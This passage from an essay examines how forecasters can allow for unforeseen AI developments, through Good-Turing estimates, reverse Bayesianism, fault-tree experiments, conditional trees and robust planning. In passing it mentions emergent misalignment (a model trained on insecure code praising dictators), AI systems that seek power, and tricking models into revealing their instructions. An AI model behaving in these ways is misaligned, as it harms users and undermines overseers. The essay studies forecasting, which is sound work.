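In *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1972) argued that people cannot predict social events in the way they predict physical ones. His book *After Virtue* (1981) illustrates one reason with a conversation in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The forecaster has now invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody will invent it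 later.

The story shows that nobody can fully describe a new idea before anyone has it. But the forecaster could have predicted the invention's effect, an easier way to move heavy logs, without thinking of a wheel. If the tribe had adopted a new tool about every five years, the forecaster could also have expected two more in the next ten without knowing what they would be. Similarly, the experts on the LEAP panel could estimate the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem without knowing the solution. Claude Shannon could roughly describe the type of computer that would recognise patterns, decades before anyone built a good one.

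Popper accepted some of this. He wrote that his argument did not rule out every social prediction, and that economists, for example, could still predict what would happen under given conditions.

Rough predictions can't reveal consequences that depend on the details of an idea nobody has had yet, though. Someone who expects an easier way to move logs can plan bigger buildings, but has no reason to think of chariots or potter's wheels.

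The argument also applies only to ideas that nobody has. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly worked out a method of encryption that academics rediscovered and published in 1977. He could have predicted their discovery in detail. AI forecasters have missed several developments that somebody had already thought of, including AI companions, proofs that nobody can understand, and Minerva's method of taking the most common of many answers. Survey organisers could have asked about all three if they had talked to the right people.

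Betley's finding that a model trained on insecure code may praise dictators required no new concept either. Anyone familiar with language models could have written that sentence in 2020, but nobody had a reason to choose it over the others. If there are a hundred ways to train a model and a hundred ways for it to misbehave, there are 10,000 such sentences. The difficulty is searching through them, and computers can help with that. Chen and colleagues have since put thousands of questions like this to AI models.

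### Leaving room for "something else"

Probability theory normally starts from a complete list of possibilities whose probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster in 2010 considers three ways to build the first program that can hold a good conversation, and gives 50% to rules written by hand, 30% to a computer copy of a human brain and 20% to simulated evolution. The list omits a program trained to predict text, so no amount of evidence can raise that option's probability above zero.

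Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, distinguishes events that nobody thought of from events that someone considered and judged impossible. An event that nobody thought of may still seem quite plausible afterwards.

The usual repair is to add a final entry, "none of the above", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called the *catch-all hypothesis*. The probabilities can then add up to 100% even if the list is incomplete. But the forecaster has to decide how much probability to give the new entry, and that probability is hard to update. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the evidence most likely. Nobody can work out how likely the evidence would be under "none of the above" without knowing which possibilities it covers.

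In ordinary updating, a person rules out some possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that a person who discovers a new possibility should scale down the probabilities of all the old ones by the same factor. If the forecaster learns about text prediction and gives it a 60% probability, each old possibility keeps 40% of its earlier probability.

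| Method | Before the discovery | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 50% | 20% |
| Copy of a brain | 30% | 12% |
| Simulated evolution | 20% | 8% |
| Text prediction | not on the list | 60% |

The first three methods keep their ratio of 5 to 3 to 2. If text prediction later proved hopeless, the forecaster would rule it out and return to the original figures. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose between options. One of these is that a discovery doesn't change anyone's attitude to familiar risks.

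The fixed ratio is the weak point, because learning that a program can pick up language from examples should make hand-written rules look worse compared with evolution, which also manages without them. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) dealt with the extreme case by allowing a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. But a discovery can also change the relative odds of two possibilities without ruling out either, and forecasters who had got the order of events wrong would need to make that kind of change.

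Neither the catch-all nor the rule determines how much probability a forecaster should reserve in advance. The forecaster chose the 60% in the example. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect to be surprised. Such people have some belief about how likely they are to discover an unknown consequence, and they assign a value to that consequence even though they can't describe it and it may not exist. The theory shows how to infer that belief from their choices, but not what the belief should be. In *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces*, Smithson (2019) found very few guidelines for forming beliefs about an incomplete list of possible outcomes, and very little research on how people do it.

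### Counting the things seen once

Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many animals in a forest belong to species they haven't seen yet. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) shows that if a biologist catches *N* animals at random and *n*₁ species turn up exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about *n*₁ ÷ *N*. Good credited the formula to Alan Turing, who had worked it out while breaking codes in the Second World War. Statisticians later used the same approach to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew.

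To see why it works, suppose the biologist sets aside one captured animal at random. Its species is missing from the rest of the catch only if no other animal of that species was caught, which has probability *n*₁ ÷ *N*. The next animal caught is also a random animal compared with an almost identical catch, so the chance that its species is new is about the same.

Suppose a historian lists 50 important developments in AI and sorts them into types, such as "a model passes a professional exam" or "thieves copy somebody's voice". Fifteen of the 50 are each the only one of their type. The chance that the next development will be of a new type is about 15 ÷ 50, or 30%.

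| Times the type has occurred | Number of types | Share of past developments | Estimated chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | unknown | 0% | 30% |
| Once | 15 | 30% | 24% |
| Twice | 6 | 24% | 18% |
| Three times | 3 | 18% | 8% |
| Four times or more | 2 | 28% | 20% |

The 30% has to come from the types already on the list, so each of those gets less than its share of past occurrences. To estimate the combined probability of the types that have occurred *r* times, Good multiplied the number of types that have occurred *r* + 1 times by *r* + 1 and divided by *N*. For the types seen once, that gives 2 × 6 ÷ 50, or 24%. (With real data he would first have smoothed the counts, because small ones are erratic.) A sample of 50 is too small for a precise answer. By a standard approximation, the 95% range around the 30% is about 11% to 49%.

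The catch-all hypothesis lacked this number. With such a list, the organisers of a forecasting tournament could warn readers that perhaps a third of what happens next will be of a type that none of their questions covers, but they still would not know what it will be.

Zabell reached a similar estimate in a different way. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan had suggested adding one extra slot, for kinds not yet seen, to the usual formula for predicting the next observation. Zabell describes an urn that produces the same probabilities. It starts with a single black ball. Whenever somebody draws the black ball, they put it back along with a ball of a new colour. Whenever they draw a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. If the black ball is θ times as likely to be drawn as any one coloured ball, the chance of a new colour after *N* draws is θ ÷ (*N* + θ).

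Zabell showed that this rule is less arbitrary than it looks, because it follows from a natural way of representing complete ignorance about what the kinds are. But the rule doesn't set the value of θ, which greatly affects the result. After 50 draws, a θ of 1 gives a 2% chance of something new. If the historian instead chooses the θ that would produce 15 one-of-a-kind developments on average, θ is 21 and the chance is 21 ÷ 71, or 29.6%. The two methods agree once the historian uses the same data for both.

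The estimate also depends on how the historian classifies developments. Biologists mostly agree on what a species is, but there is no standard list of types of AI development. A historian who used broad types, such as "a model does some new office task", might find only three one-offs among the 50 developments and estimate 6%. One who described every development in detail would find all 50 unique and estimate 100%. When ChatGPT did five of the tasks in Grace's survey, a historian could have counted that as five developments or one.

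A more serious problem is that both methods assume the future resembles the past. Good imagined a random sample from a fixed population. Zabell's rule requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the same 50 developments would have been equally likely in any other order. This is reasonable for beetles in a forest, because catching one beetle doesn't create new species, but AI developments lead to others. Nobody could have become emotionally attached to a language model, or tricked one into revealing its instructions, before language models existed. Under Zabell's rule with a θ of 21, the chance of something new falls to 4% after 500 observations. In a field where each invention makes others possible, it could just as well rise. Zabell mentions a model by Theo Kuipers in which the chance of a new kind never falls to zero, but somebody still has to choose the rate.

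A historian could check the assumption by applying Good's formula to the first half of the list and counting how many types in the second half were new. If many more were new than the formula predicted, the rate would be rising, and 30% would be too low.

### The car that won't start

In practice, most people probably leave too little room for what isn't on a list. The best-known evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). Participants saw a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use these diagrams to estimate, for example, the risk of accidents at nuclear plants. This one covered reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches for specific groups of causes, such as a weak battery, and a seventh for "all other problems".

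Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch. A group of 93 saw the full diagram, a group of 29 saw it without three of the branches, and a group of 26 saw it without the other three. The researchers warned everyone that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the average answers.

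| Cause | Full diagram | Short diagram A | Short diagram B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct figure for "all other problems" | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

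The correct figures assume that people who saw a short diagram held the same beliefs as those who saw the full one. They should then have moved all the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems". People with diagram A moved only 16% of it there, and people with diagram B moved 28%. They gave the rest to the causes they could see.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the full diagram gave 6% to "all other problems", so those who saw diagram A should have given it 44.1%, but they gave it 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems", which looks better than the students' result, but the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics.

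Russo and Kolzow (1994) later tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The missing causes may not have come to mind, people may have been unsure which branch a cause belonged to, or they may have trusted the researchers to list everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to any estimate of this kind, and that uncertainty about branches sometimes made the problem worse.

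The arrangement of a list also affects people's judgments. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a cause more important when a diagram split it into two branches. Slovic and colleagues also report that people who saw a short diagram thought cars were less likely to fail to start for any reason. A survey with twenty questions about benchmarks and one about society might therefore influence what respondents think is important, in addition to omitting other topics.

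Every driver has heard of ignition trouble, so the experiment shows that people neglect causes they already know about. It didn't test how they would treat a cause that nobody knows about. But if experienced mechanics forget the ignition when it isn't listed, a blank line at the end of an AI survey is unlikely to be enough to draw out worries the survey leaves out. Few respondents to Grace's 2023 survey added a worry of their own.

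### Writing more questions

The obvious remedy is to ask more questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions and later look up the answers. The agents wrote 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of text, most of them news articles. Other agents then checked the questions and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. A human expert examined 100 of these and found only three impossible to settle fairly.

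The system needed the news articles because language models that generated subjects unaided tended to repeat themselves and also made factual errors. One such error was a question about whether a space mission would take place by the end of 2025, when the organisers had already moved it to 2026.

The questions therefore resemble their sources. Regulation and policy was the largest of the 12 subject groups, with 22.5% of the questions, and only the group on commercial space launches was mainly about a technology. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from news favours current affairs over science. Their checks also favour events that can be defined precisely in advance, because a question needed the top mark for clarity to be kept. Strange new developments are often hard to define, so the checks that make the questions reliable probably also remove some of the more original ones.

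*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that starts from research papers instead. This looks more promising for technology, because methods often appear in papers before they change anything. A system given the papers behind Minerva might have generated a question about how much models would gain by answering a problem many times. But it would have had to pick that idea out from thousands that came to nothing.

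Another option is to accept less precise questions. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list of suggestions for forecasters, proposes a "resolution council" that would use its own judgement on questions with no clear source for the answer. Such a council could decide whether AI had changed friendship, or even whether the year's most important development had been on anyone's list. But forecasters would then partly be predicting the council's opinions.

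Longer lists of questions can include possibilities that are new to a tournament, but the ideas nearly always come from something a person has already written. Longer lists should help most with surprises like Betley's, which people can describe in familiar words but have no reason to pick out. When AI can write and answer 10,000 questions cheaply, people can include a question without having a particular reason to choose it.

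### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for better questions rather than more questions. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which earlier events would change that estimate. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram of events that shows the probability of extinction if each one happens. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions.

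They ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how far the answer is likely to move someone's opinion. As a simplified example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 3% and the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 at 20%. An accident would raise the extinction estimate to 9%, and no accident would lower it to 1.5%. Learning the answer therefore has a 20% chance of moving the estimate by 6 points and an 80% chance of moving it by 1.5 points, which averages 2.4 points. Now suppose another event would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The average movement is then about 0.1 points, so that question ranks far lower.

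Eight superforecasters rated the new questions from the interviews, and seven rated popular AI questions from existing forecasting sites. Among questions due for an answer in 2030, the new ones were rated nine times as informative on average. This may be partly because people often choose questions on those sites out of interest in the event itself. There were also few raters, and they were estimating how much they would change their minds in the future, which nobody can check until the answers arrive.

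The researchers also looked at whether the questions were new. Of 31 suggestions about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, existing forecasting sites covered two entirely or mostly, 12 partly, 12 hardly at all and five not at all. Only one member of the team made these judgements, but the gap is large. Experts had been thinking about possibilities that the sites had mostly left out, such as AI systems that seek power.

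So the interviews did find questions that nobody had put to forecasters. Many of the experts also said the exercise had made them think in new ways, so some of the ideas may have been new even to them. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay about comparing such diagrams, describes how a forecaster who studies somebody else's diagram may also find a factor missing from their own.

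The method has two built-in limits. The interviewers wanted events leading towards or away from extinction, so an expert who foresaw teenagers confiding in chatbots had little reason to mention it. They also asked for events that the expert thought at least 10% likely, given the earlier events in the tree. That threshold makes sense for finding useful warning signs, but it excludes anything the expert considers far-fetched. Ranking the events by value of information then favours likely ones again. Conditional trees are therefore better suited to collecting and ranking possibilities that experts already take seriously than to finding ones they would dismiss.

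### Scenarios and horizon scanning

Scenario writers only need to work out what would follow from what they have already written, and don't need to justify each event with a probability of 10%. This can lead them to possibilities that no list contained. Kokotajlo's question about chatbots' feelings, for example, combined two things he already expected, good chatbots and millions of people talking to them.

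*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments prepare for several AI futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. It also suggests bringing in historians of technology, cognitive scientists and others who might notice what AI forecasters overlook.

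There is little evidence that scenarios find the right possibilities. Supporters often mention the oil company Shell, whose planners had described an oil crisis before the one in 1973. But companies have written many scenarios, and people remember the one that came true. A vivid story can also make an event seem more likely than it is, which is the opposite of the error in the fault-tree experiment, where people gave too little weight to what they could not see. Slovic and colleagues describe how biologists in the 1970s raised remote dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. The scarier speculations received more publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

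Horizon scanners look for early signs of change in research papers, patents, start-ups and odd news stories. They can find developments that already exist but that few people have noticed, like Cocks's encryption if it had not been secret. In 2009 the zoologist William Sutherland and colleagues used this approach to choose 15 little-known issues that might affect wildlife. Ten years later, they judged that five had become widely important, including microplastics and synthetic meat. Six had had moderate effects, one had had a small effect, and three had not emerged. That is a respectable record for issues chosen because they were little known. But the team graded its own list, and the review covered only those issues, so it can't show how many important ones the scan missed.

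A similar scan of AI in 2021 could well have found the first models that wrote code, or the people who were already treating chatbots as friends, but it could not have found emergent misalignment, because there was no sign of it until Betley's team ran the experiment.

### Plans that don't depend on the list

The remaining approach is to accept that the list of possibilities will be incomplete and choose plans that work in many different futures. This reduces the harm from missing some, but it doesn't find new ones or weigh known ones.

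In the invented example with five milestones, a government that planned its retraining around the forecast helped the wrong workers. If it had put the same money into a fund for anyone who lost work to a machine, the order of the milestones would not have mattered. The fund would also have covered occupations that nobody had thought to include. It might have cost more to run, since officials could not have booked the courses in advance.

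RAND recommends flexible plans for the same reason, along with triggers for reviewing them. One trigger is AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require governments to revise any plan that assumed slow progress. These triggers are a good defence against being wrong about speed, but they are a list of expected events, so a government that watched only for them could miss other kinds of change. RAND bases its advice on the experience of defence planners, who have often found that preparing for a hard case also helps in easier ones. It does not cite trials comparing flexible plans with other plans.

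Flexibility can also depend on an assumption that nobody noticed. Slovic and colleagues mention the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The engineers designed them to be independent, so that if one failed the others would still work. But the cables that controlled them ran close together, and in 1975 a single fire damaged all five. The plan covered the failure of any one system for any reason, including reasons nobody had imagined, but it didn't cover a shared cause that affected them all. A city that relied on five AI products from different companies would be in a similar position if all five ran on the same model.

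When the European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, it also tried to allow for uses it hadn't foreseen. Article 7 would let it add new high-risk uses without rewriting the law, though only in the eight areas already listed. This would have worked well for a new kind of hiring software but was little help with general-purpose models.
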